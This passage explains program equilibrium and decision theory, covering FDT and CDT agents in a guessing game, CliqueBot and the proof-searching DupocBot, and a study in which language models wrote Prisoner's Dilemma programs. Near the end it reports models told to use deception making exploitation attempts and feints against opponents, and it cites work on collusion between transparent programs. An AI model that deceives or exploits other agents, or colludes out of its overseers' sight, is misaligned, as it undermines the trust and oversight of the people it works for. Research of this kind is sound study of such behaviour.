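In the last game, every agent names a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer her number is to two thirds of the average. The population begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents who guess at random. An FDT agent assumes that the other FDT agents will name the same number as she does. In the first round she therefore names 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average, while CDT agents name 23.68. The population settles at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT. CDT agents survive because everyone names zero once the random guessers have almost disappeared.

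The CDT agents make this mistake because Topper programmed them to ignore other CDT agents when they estimate the average. CDT doesn't require this, since an agent can predict what others will guess without believing that her own guess affects theirs. Topper admits that this part of the model is rather shallow.

### Programs that cooperate after reading each other

A disguise like Bob's is useless against opponents who can read his code. But if each player's choice depends on the other's, there may be no consistent pair of choices, or more than one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player resolves to do the same as her opponent, while he resolves to do the opposite of what she does. No pair of moves satisfies both resolutions. If each resolves to copy the other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing determines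 which.

Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided the problem by arranging them in levels. At the lowest level, players simply cooperate or defect. At each higher level, one player may choose a rule that responds to whatever the other can choose at the level below. From the third level up, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate. For example, one player copies her opponent, and he cooperates only with someone who copies him. The encyclopedia raises two questions: how the players would agree on a level, and why either should expect the other to carry out a visible intention when breaking it would be more beneficial. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids the second question by treating the strategies as designs for agents. A program built to cooperate under certain conditions has no later opportunity to abandon that rule.

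In the two-player game, a CliqueBot compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two such programs are in equilibrium, because replacing either of them would make the other defect. However, a CliqueBot also defects against a program that differs from it by a single space, even if the two would always behave in the same way. Two groups of CliqueBots with slightly different code would therefore always defect against each other. No program can do best in every population, because each group defects against every program that the other cooperates with.

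DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This seems circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The reason it works is a result in logic called Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that the two programs cooperate. If there is a short enough proof of S, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove S, and the programs find the proof. Critch and colleagues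 showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate in this way, using a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since put the theory into Lean, a program that checks proofs, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

DupocBot has a weakness when programs reproduce. It cooperates with programs that always cooperate, because it can easily prove that they will. In a population of DupocBots, such programs score as well as everyone else, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. A TDT player would keep their numbers down, because it would defect against an unconditional cooperator in a two-player game.

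Even a CDT player can have reason to submit one of these programs, because her opponent reads it after she submits it. TDT players act differently from CDT players when no one can read anyone else's program. Alice's neighbours cooperate because they think their choices are linked, whereas CDT players in their position would all defect.

Most real players can learn something about each other but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues represented this by giving each program a set of probabilities for what its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. With full information, the probabilities single out one program, but with none they are the same whatever the opponent is, so each player is in effect choosing a move in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores become more common. The more the programs could learn about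 each other, the more cooperation the populations reached, and the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium. This fits both Topper's results and the story of Bob, who does well because nobody can learn anything about him. Like Topper, they let the programs compete within a fixed set, so the result does not show what would happen if new kinds of program could appear.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs instead. They first tested whether the models could understand such code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when almost every name in the code was replaced with meaningless text.

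Pairs of models then wrote programs to play each other, and could revise them nine times after seeing their opponent's previous code and the results. Some models were told only to score as highly as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive models made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative models relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main ones to imitate their opponents directly.

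Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma at a time, and its author knew that the opponent would see the code before writing the next version. A CDT player would also have reason to cooperate under those conditions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then studied populations of models with the three kinds of instructions and found that the populations came close to equilibria between programs. They also cite an earlier experiment in which programs that learned by trial and error could see each other's strategies but still did not settle on cooperation.
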